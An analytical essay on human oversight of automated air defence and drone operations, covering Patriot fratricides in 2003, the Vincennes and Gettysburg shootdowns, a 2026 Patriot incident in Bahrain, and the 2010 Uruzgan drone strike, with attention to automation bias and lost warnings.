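The Defense Science Board gave more weight to faulty equipment and missing information than Hawley does. It identified three main shortfalls, and only the third concerns how the Army expected operators to behave.

First, the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Second, the links between Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft were too weak for crews to share a picture of the sky. The board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the war. Its largely automatic protocol made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

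With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate would produce a troubling share of false alarms. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 20,000 sorties, it would do so about twice in 41,000. If it also detected all nine real missiles, nearly one alarm in five would be false. An operator who had heard only that the software was almost never wrong about an aircraft could easily conclude that an alarm was almost certainly right.

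The actual number of false alarms may have been higher. The published summary of the board's report (the full version is classified) does not give the number of false tracks crews recognised and ignored, so we can't tell whether they let nearly all of them through or caught dozens and missed two.

Technical failures are enough to explain why the system misclassified the Tornado. According to the British board, a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Training explains why the crew was unlikely to stop the error. Poor communications made that training matter more, because they left the crew with less evidence to check the display against. The F/A-18 might not have been fired on if headquarters had been clearly shown that the batteries would fire as soon as their launchers were ready, whatever the tactical director thought of the software.

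The crews' speed also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements against ballistic missiles to be successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of those missiles caused any injuries or damage. If crews had always waited for more evidence, they might not have shot down the Tornado, but they might also have let a missile through.

### Hawley's claim about poorly trained crews

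The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. In his best-known conclusion, Hawley warns against giving operators this control only on paper, because an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

A crew that approves every engagement the software proposes will shoot at the same targets as automatic mode would, only slightly later. If the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, human approval did not prevent the error. The Pentagon already required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley found that the requirement had little effect because nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, he writes, it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

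Hawley's claim goes further than the evidence, which consists of experience and two shootdowns rather than measurements of how often crews catch errors. Even a badly trained crew might reject some obvious mistakes that automatic mode would act on. The Army could test the claim by inserting false tracks into simulator sessions and comparing which ones crews let the system fire at with which ones the software would have fired at by itself.

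Hawley's paper also leaves it unclear how much training would be enough. He wants operators to practise on "tough cases" until they learn when the system deserves trust. But he admits he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this work, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, better training would reduce wrong engagements but could not make the operator a dependable safeguard. Kahn and colleagues observe that more human involvement is not a complete answer either, since the Navy's Aegis crews have made a lethal mistake of their own.

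Hawley wants to keep automatic mode, since operators who insisted on checking each track could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. But he wants commanders to use it only where its speed matters more than its weaknesses, which was roughly the aim of the original guidance.

### What changed afterwards

The first change came after Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units' engagements, forbade them to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so Hawley thinks this rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

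The Army later added oversight to its engagement procedures. It also accepted that the system can be wrong, which Hawley thinks may be the most important change. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to query the system about its classifications. The British board's recommendations concerned the aircraft. The commander who reviewed them wanted an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

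According to Hawley, by 2017 the Army had still not substantially lengthened training and had mostly added new material to old courses. It also routinely moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley does not say how many tests or mistakes there were, so readers cannot tell from his account whether crews had improved. His account does suggest that adding the 2003 incidents to the curriculum prepared operators better for those incidents than for unfamiliar ones.

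### Patriot incidents since 2003

No US investigation made public since then appears to have blamed a Patriot crew for shooting down a friendly aircraft, either in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 or before it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged and attributes none of the losses to Patriot.

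Friendly fire destroyed three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might suggest a ground battery. Patriot was also not responsible for the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it by mistake.

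A Patriot missile was involved in an explosion that injured 32 people in Bahrain on 9 March. Central Command blamed an Iranian drone and called reports of a failed Patriot a "LIE". Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved but said it had intercepted a drone (Landay, Pell and Hartman, 2026, *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*). Neither government provided evidence of the drone. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) used video and satellite images to conclude, with moderate-to-high confidence, that a US-operated battery had fired the interceptor. They thought its explosion at low altitude had caused most of the damage.

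The researchers' analysis can't show why the crew fired, which mode the battery was in, or whether anyone questioned the target. The missile's low path might indicate a malfunction, but they could not rule out that the crew had aimed it that way. Only the military's own records could show what the operators saw and did. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, so the lack of a public finding nine months after the Bahrain explosion is weak evidence that the crew and the system performed well.

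## Why have Aegis crews shot down the wrong aircraft when people made the decision?

Having people identify each target and decide whether to fire does not always prevent mistakes, though it is one obvious remedy if Patriot crews fired at friendly aircraft because they left too much to the software. The US Navy has long worked roughly this way with Aegis, the air defence system on its cruisers and destroyers, and its crews have still shot down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another.

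### How a crew uses Aegis

Aegis combines a long-range radar with computers that follow many objects at once and guide missiles to them. As with Patriot, the crew sees each object as a track and chooses how much of the work to automate. The Navy calls the rules that a crew switches on in the computer "doctrine", and Kahn and colleagues list them in their 2024 comparison of Aegis with Patriot.

| Setting | What the software does | What the crew does |
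|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track | Judges whether it is friendly, unknown or hostile |
| IFF doctrine | Queries aircraft in a chosen area | Weighs the replies |
| Identification doctrine | Assigns an identity from location, speed, course and IFF | Can still identify the track by hand |
| Drop-track doctrine | Removes likely false tracks, such as weather | Sees a less cluttered display |
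| Auto SM doctrine | Picks out threats and alerts the crew | Must order each engagement |
| Auto-Special doctrine | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

The crew works in the combat information centre, a darkened room full of consoles. On Vincennes, an operator could select a track and read its course, speed, altitude and IFF replies on a small screen. Operators reported what they saw over a voice circuit to an air warfare officer, who advised the captain. The captain and his senior officers mainly watched four large screens, which mapped the tracks but could not show their altitude as it changed. A reading could therefore pass through two or three people between the radar and the man who turned the firing key.

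### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's guidance and training favoured the machine, while the Navy favours the person, although the two services have used similar technology. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and Navy documents make them responsible for the result. A 1991 training manual warns that IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and advises crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply.

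The manual is weaker evidence of caution than it first appears. It also says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who follows this advice treats the aircraft as hostile even while doubting the equipment. The manual also came out three years after Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it can't show how the Navy had trained that crew.

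### USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its crew had reason to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark.

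Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, and two missiles from Vincennes hit it seven minutes later. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported and remembered. The U.S. Department of Defense published the inquiry's report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

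| | On the ship's data tapes | In the crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when hit | Descending, to 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 383 knots when hit | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

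The mistake began with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. About three minutes after the airliner took off, the sailor supervising identification saw a Mode II reply on a separate control box and reported a possible F-14. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield, but the area the box was querying did not move with the track. It stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds, while atmospheric conditions carried signals further than usual.

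The tactical information coordinator recalled querying the aircraft again and getting only Mode III. This should have raised doubts, but it did not rule out a fighter, because US ships had seen Iranian military aircraft use every IFF mode and sometimes fly along commercial routes.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the coordinator began reporting that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. He thought the gunboats were distracting the senior officers and broke in at every pause on the circuit. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others supported his account, but Fogarty could not establish whether they had reached it independently.

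Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, and an attacking F-14 ought to descend. Fogarty also considered simpler mistakes. The coordinator might have confused range with altitude on his screen, or called out shrinking ranges that his listeners took for altitudes.

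In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), then the head of the Navy's history office, puts more of the fault on the software. Cox writes that Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards a carrier far away. When the captain asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, he received accurate information about the jet.

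The tapes partly support this. They show that an operator briefly called up track 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner. But one mistaken lookup would not explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent over the last few miles. Both explanations may be partly right, since confusion over the track number may have led to a false report that the crew was already inclined to believe.

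Whatever caused the report, the air warfare officer could have caught the error by looking at the screen in front of him, but he passed the report to the captain as fact. He later told investigators that the data had meant little to him because he "reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. His deference to his colleagues resembles the strong trust in a machine that the Army taught Patriot crews.

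Captain Will Rogers had no practical way to check the aircraft's identity himself. He did not normally use his console's small screen, since his operators were better trained to read it. He had learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before deciding to fire. In that time he was also directing the gunboat fight, one of his guns jammed, and a sharp turn threw books and equipment around the room. He held fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile point at which he had planned to shoot, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the team continued to identify it as an F-14.

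Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, and he issued the air warfare officer a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling the letter, and the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and did not answer warnings. He wrote that Rogers could suspect the aircraft was linked to the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, which no one did.

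If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner. The plane's crew had to prove they were harmless without knowing that anyone suspected them. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency the ship was calling on.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one, climbing after take-off. They are right about the climb, but they overstate the system's ability to identify aircraft. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. When the track first crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy", and a colleague later tagged it as an F-14 on a large screen. The labels that the crew saw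 therefore suggested an enemy aircraft, although the computer contained evidence that it was an airliner.

The Vincennes crew believed a misleading IFF reply from one piece of equipment and neglected accurate readings from another. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they thought the radar was unreliable. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. It would be an example of algorithm aversion if Aegis had displayed "civilian aircraft" and the crew had rejected it, but Aegis made no such recommendation.

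The crew would probably have done better to rely more on the ship's computers. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information they provided. This is unusually direct evidence that adding human reports to a machine's data can make a decision worse.

People outside the ship did trust Aegis, with unfortunate results. David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles away with a less capable radar and judged the aircraft to be no threat. According to Cox, he assumed that the Aegis crew had a better picture than he did and kept his assessment to himself. Confidence in Aegis also influenced Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who approved the engagement from another ship. Both men were right about the radar, but they received the Vincennes crew's interpretation, and Less had no live data link to check it against.

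The Navy had an interest in clearing its new system. Time reported in 1988 that senior officers had feared the disaster would discredit Aegis, and that leaked findings blamed the operators. Cox adds that the first public version of the investigation omitted some details, including that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. The central finding about altitude is still well supported, because the crew of Sides also saw the aircraft climbing. But the tapes could not show what Rogers and his air warfare officer had selected on their own consoles.

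### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, the crew of Gettysburg had the opposite problem, because they trusted equipment that was failing. The cruiser was responsible for the air defence of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the carrier's jets were returning from the group's first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and the group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones.

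Gettysburg's crew mistook two approaching F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The two aviators in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report in December 2025.

The crew had two main electronic ways to recognise a friendly jet, and both were unreliable. One was Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. It had been failing for weeks, and Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. The other was IFF, which had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date information on the display. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working.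 Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems worked. Such a belief can lead a crew to misread a missing reply. Imagine a crew sees 100 friendly jets and 100 missiles, all unidentified. If a working IFF gets a reply from 98 of the jets, 102 tracks stay silent, and 100 of those, or 98 percent, are missiles. If the IFF is dead, all 200 tracks stay silent, and only half are missiles. A silent track looks the same on the display in both cases, so a crew that wrongly believes its IFF works can reason soundly and still shoot at a friendly jet.

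Other evidence was missing or misleading that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Commanders had reassigned some strike jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, and some messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser thought every friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had the two jets tagged as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

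The public accounts do not explain how an aircraft labeled "unknown" came to be classified as a cruise missile. A sailor may have made that judgment, or the software may have proposed it and the sailors agreed. If the software proposed it, the crew's mistake would look much more like automation bias. The investigators did attribute the decision to fire to the captain, so Aegis did not fire by itself.

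Gettysburg's crew also had little recent practice with the people they were protecting. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea a few days earlier and took no part in planning the strikes. One strike group official told investigators that joint training had become a list of events to complete, with no time to try something else when a method failed. The Navy had sent Vincennes to the Gulf early, so it missed two exercises meant for ships going there, although Fogarty judged its training adequate.

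### Almost five minutes without an order

The investigators did not accept faulty equipment as an excuse. They found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The strike group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and stepping in when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

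This is compatible with the failures of IFF and Link 16 because different people had different information. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

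The safeguard worked poorly, but most of the five-minute delay made no difference to the two jets. Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. An order would have had to come within seconds to stop the second shot, and only an earlier warning could have saved the first aircraft. A quick order would also have protected a third friendly jet, which Gettysburg had targeted but did not fire on. The investigators thought the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot.

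The Gettysburg investigators called the captain's decision imprudent, whereas Fogarty had called Rogers's decision prudent. This is partly because they used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had used, much of it wrong. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain by "the totality of information available" to him, and considered his ability to find out about the faulty equipment. Rogers would have been harder to clear by that standard, because the correct altitude was available on his own ship. The newer standard is more useful for judging oversight because it covers whether the captain's team gave him what he needed, but it can be unfair to a captain if the faults began with people above him.

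The Navy relieved Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. It has not said what other action it took against individuals. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the risks building up in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged a "questioning attitude".

### What the Navy changed

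Fogarty's 1988 recommendations covered the equipment as well as the crew. He wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF query follow a selected track. He also suggested that some target drones in live exercises imitate airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire. Crowe asked for displays that separated crucial information from the rest.

After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF problem affected other types of ship too. More than 30 of its surface warships had been in sustained combat in the region over the previous two years, which suggests that a fault can persist for a long time even in heavy use. Officials told TWZ in December 2025 that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since then, and that the work was continuing. That sum covers more than the faults on Gettysburg. The Navy also began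 15 training initiatives, but officials gave no cost for them.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives a narrower explanation than this spending implies. Its summary of the shootdown cites too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. Someone who read only the summary would think the crew had misread good equipment. The Navy does not appear to have published any test of whether crews now catch more misidentified aircraft.

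### Does the Army–Navy contrast survive?

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024, a month before Gettysburg fired on the jets. The shootdown fits their warning that the Navy's approach does not remove the risk of accidents, but fits less well with their claim that the Navy teaches sailors to doubt the system. The 1991 manual had told crews to suspect the IFF when an aircraft did not answer, yet Gettysburg's crew assumed that it was working, as did the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

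The contrast between the Army and the Navy is better supported as an account of official rules than of how crews behave. Its evidence comes from manuals, guidance and a few accidents, and no published experiment seems to have given Army and Navy operators the same wrong outputs to catch. The policies did differ, since Patriot's guidance made automatic engagement the default, while on Gettysburg a captain decided to fire. Trusting a sensor is arguably different from letting software choose targets, and one badly prepared ship does not show that the whole Navy has abandoned its scepticism. But the accidents can't settle which approach is safer, because the number of correct decisions crews made is unknown.

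The Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns also make it hard to recommend that crews trust their equipment either more or less. An order to rely on the display might have saved Flight 655, but Gettysburg's display marked friendly jets as unknown. Gettysburg's crew might have sought confirmation if ordered to doubt the equipment, but the same order would have given Vincennes's crew another reason to ignore the radar. Each captain needed someone to tell him which of his sources was sound at that moment. The Navy's preference for human decisions gave both captains the authority to hold fire but did not ensure that they had that information.

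## How do drone crews divide judgment between people and machines?

On 21 February 2010, the crew of a US Predator drone followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than three hours before American helicopters destroyed them. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. People, not an algorithm, had judged the vehicles hostile, despite other people's doubts. A drone crew should be better placed to catch such a mistake than the captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg, who had minutes to decide and depended mostly on the people around them. The crew can watch one vehicle for hours, while analysts and commanders elsewhere see the same video.

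### Who takes part in a mission

The crew of a Predator drone, or its larger successor, the Reaper, usually works from a base in the United States. Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, cites an estimate that operating one of these drones for 24 hours takes 210 people, 61 of them deployed abroad. Only a few of the 210 take part directly in a strike.

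| Person | Usual place | Part in a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | US base | Flies the aircraft, commands the crew and speaks on the radio |
| Sensor operator | With the pilot | Points the cameras and aims the weapons |
| Mission intelligence coordinator | With the pilot | Exchanges typed messages with analysts and headquarters |
| Screeners | Another US base | Study the video and report people, weapons and movements |
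| Ground controller | With the troops or at a nearby command post | Links the aircraft with the ground commander and clears them to fire |
| Ground force commander | With the troops | Decides whether to strike |
| Military lawyer | Headquarters | Advises on the rules when someone asks |

The military calls the ground controller a joint terminal attack controller. When a strike looks likely, an off-duty pilot also joins the crew as a safety observer. In 2010, the aircraft's equipment supplied a picture, and people had to interpret it.

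### Getting close enough to watch

Few outsiders have seen this work because crews may discuss its details only with people who have a security clearance. Cullen had the advantage of being an Air Force fighter pilot when he wrote his 2011 MIT thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*. He combined a history of the Reaper with ethnography, the close study of people in their own surroundings, to describe how crews spread over several sites find and share the information they use to kill targets. He concluded that trust in automation, experience, skill and social interactions all shaped how people and machines worked together. He also attributed some of what he saw to the crews' professional identities. On this account, how readily crew members believe a tool depends on more than its accuracy.

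For *24/7*, Elish (2018) spent fourteen months between 2010 and 2015 doing anthropological fieldwork among people who ran, planned or assessed Air Force drone operations. She found a gap between what people imagined "autonomous" aircraft could do and the constant human effort that kept them working. She did her fieldwork in the United States, so it is better evidence of how crews and their commanders saw the work than of how troops in Afghanistan saw the crews.

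Researchers without this access have had to find other sources. The military's own training was closed to Jackman (2023), so for *'Manning' the 'unmanned'* she took a private company's course and attended two military drone conferences in London. She learned about staff shortages and delays in the video feed, but when she tried to ask how the work affected operators, delegates steered her towards recruitment figures. A conference is probably a poor place to hear about workarounds, since the speakers represent their organisations.

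First-hand accounts are also scarce. In *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Jevglevskaja and Galliott found only three books by people who had worked in drone operations, and they warned against generalising from so few. The largest study they cite, by the Air Force colonel Joseph Campo, drew on interviews with 111 crew members from 13 squadrons. None of them thought the work was comparable to a computer game, and other operators said their hearts raced when the troops they were supporting came under fire. This counts against the popular idea that distance makes crews indifferent. But crews who care intensely about the troops they support may be quick to see a threat to them.

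The fullest record of a crew at work comes from the military's inquiry into the Uruzgan strike. Major General Timothy McHale's report has more than 2,000 pages of appendices, including interviews and a transcript of what the Predator crew said and heard.

### How the screeners' doubts were lost

That night a US Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police had landed near the village of Khod to look for an explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. Before dawn, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles driving towards the village. When the gunship ran low on fuel and left, the Predator crew, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, watched the vehicles alone.

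The screeners, in Florida, could type messages to the crew's intelligence coordinator, but they could not speak to the ground controller or hear what the pilot told him. A warning therefore had to pass through the coordinator, then the pilot, then the controller to reach the commander. If each of them passed on a warning intact four times out of five, only about half of the warnings would reach the commander intact.

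The geographer Derek Gregory pieced together the messages from McHale's file for *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on his site Geographical Imaginations.

| Local time | What the screeners reported | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A possible weapon | A possible rifle |
| 5:36–5:38 | At least one child, then two children | "Two possible children" |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into a vehicle | "Potential use of human shields" |
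| From 7:10 | The vehicles were leaving and were too far away to outflank the troops | Nothing of this assessment |
| After 7:30 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children; later, one adolescent | The same figures, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The screeners had called the weapon "possible", but they had reported the children without that qualification. The sensor operator did not believe that children would be out at that hour, and the coordinator said he had not seen any. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. He passed on the report of children as "possible" too, which made them sound no more certain than the rifle. He later told McHale that the crew did this when it was unsure about a screener's report, but the crew was looking at the same video as the screeners, whose whole job was to interpret it.

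The screeners described a man helping a child into a vehicle. A minute later, without consulting them, the pilot radioed the controller to report human shields. The crew thought they had seen a scuffle. Gregory cautions that nobody can know whether the two reports described the same event.

The vehicles turned west, away from a direct route to Khod, after two F-15 jets flew noisily overhead. The controller wondered aloud whether they were avoiding contact or trying to attack his troops from the side. The lead screener had tracked them on a digital map and saw that they had passed every road they could have used for such an attack. She told the coordinator so in two messages. He answered that it was too soon to tell, and then that the jets had spooked the drivers. Neither he nor the pilot passed her assessment to the controller, who kept considering both possibilities without knowing that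 the screeners had ruled out an attack from the side.

The pilot said he had made "the most conservative call", by which he meant protecting the troops from a possible attack. One of the investigators understood a conservative call to mean holding fire, so two people who agreed to be cautious could still disagree about whether to fire.

When the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, the sensor operator guessed they were about 12, again without consulting the screeners. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The discussion had moved from whether children were present to whether they were old enough to fight.

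The request for helicopters also lost a qualification on its way to the crews. The ground commander had declared an "AirTIC", an informal device outside military doctrine that Special Forces used to bring aircraft close before any fighting began. The name came from "troops in contact" (TIC), the official call for help under fire. As the request moved through other headquarters, it became an ordinary TIC, and the helicopter crews took off believing that the troops were already in a fight. The workaround got aircraft into the air quickly, but it depended on everyone who handled the request knowing the difference between the two terms. Dropping the word that marked the emergency as a precaution made an attack seem more justified, as did adding "possible" before "children".

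The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reported that McHale found the crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. In the transcript, though, the pilot mentions possible children to the controller more than once. The screeners' reports were also partly wrong. They reported no women, although women were travelling in the vehicles, and Holder notes that they supported the crew's identification of three rifles. Nobody found any weapons afterwards. Even if every message had reached the commander intact, his picture would have been partly false, but he would have had better reasons to wait.

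### Other people who could have stepped in

Staff at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar were also watching the Predator's video, and the screeners could message them directly. The officer in charge overnight had been in the post for three weeks. He made no entry in the log for two hours and did not wake his superiors. McHale called this "a pretty passive kind of watching".

The officer who replaced him that morning noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and fetched the unit's lawyer, who arrived shortly after 8:00. At Bagram, the next headquarters up, Colonel Gus Benton's deputy argued for letting the vehicles come within sight of the troops, as the deputy used to do. Benton rejected the idea with an expletive. At 8:20, just after that exchange, he telephoned the commander at Kandahar, whom the staff had woken to take the call. Benton did not directly order a strike,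 but the commander had no doubt that Benton wanted one. The helicopters opened fire at 8:46 with the ground commander's authorisation. According to Holder, the vehicles were then 21 kilometres from Khod.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured, though Holder gives the investigators' figure as up to 16 dead. The announcement blamed the Predator crew, which it said had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blamed the command posts for not giving the ground commander the evidence and analysis that would have shown this. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, formally reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers.

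A second investigation, by Brigadier General Robert Otto of the Air Force, concluded that McHale had overstated the importance of the crew. Holder has a related objection to the many books and articles that rely on the transcript. It records everything the crew said, but other people only when they spoke to the crew by radio, so a reader naturally sees the crew at the centre. In his example, the sensor operator told the coordinator, a minute before the strike, to remember "Killchain!" The coordinator had no part in targeting, and the helicopters were going to strike first, but a reader might take this as an order to hurry up and kill, since militaries use "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Holder often finds the crew's conduct reprehensible, but he argues that their talk cannot explain a decision that other people made.

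The screeners' messages fill part of this gap by showing what the crew knew but did not pass on. The transcript still doesn't show how the controller presented the crew's reports to the ground commander, who was also receiving reports of intercepted radio calls and hearing the views of his Afghan partners. The Afghans told the team that nobody drove down from there at night with lights on unless they were coming to fight.

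None of the reviewers had both the information and the authority to stop the strike. The screener knew why the vehicles were probably not flanking but could only advise, while the ground commander could have called off the attack but never heard from her. Lack of time explains little here; a commander of Predator units once boasted of his crews, "We own time." Adding another reviewer to the video feed would not have given anyone both the information and the authority. Software that recognised children would not have done so on its own either, if its output had gone to the same crew to relay. A direct line from the screeners to the controller might have helped more, although it would have given him another voice to listen to in the middle of an operation.

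### What controllers on the ground prefer

Ground controllers depend on a crew they may never meet. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, discuss a survey experiment and interviews from 2014 and early 2015. These covered about 450 controllers and joint fires observers, who help to direct fire, from all the US services. For each scenario, respondents said whether they would prefer support from a crewed aircraft or a drone.

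Respondents preferred crewed aircraft, most strongly when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. Almost 90 percent preferred them in that case, compared with 63 percent when the risk was high for both the aircrew and the troops. In interviews, controllers chose one crewed A-10, an attack aircraft popular with ground troops, over ten remotely piloted ones.

Part of the reason was that they wanted a pilot who shared some of the danger. Some respondents imagined drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops, and many valued the reassurance of having a person overhead, which they called the "warm fuzzy". Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Their "confidence" is close to what other researchers on this subject usually call trust, and their "trust"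 is closer to reliance. Respondents didn't have to call in an aircraft, so the survey didn't record either one in action.

It also isn't clear that the controllers were judging a machine. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), a reply whose nine authors include many Predator and Reaper pilots, argues that a controller talks to a human pilot, whether overhead or in Nevada. A preference for crewed aircraft may therefore reflect distrust of a distant person. The Uruzgan case gives some support to that concern, though the crew there made mistakes because they were too eager to protect the troops, which is the reverse of what the controllers feared.

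### Experience or prejudice?

Askonas and Howard (2018) argue in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* that the controllers may simply have preferred what they knew. Howard had directed both kinds of aircraft as a controller in Iraq. They write that few controllers outside special operations could have worked with armed drones before about 2010. They compare the question about the A-10s to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between one horse and ten horseless carriages. They also object that a drone pilot, who is in no danger, can stay over a battle that might drive other pilots away.

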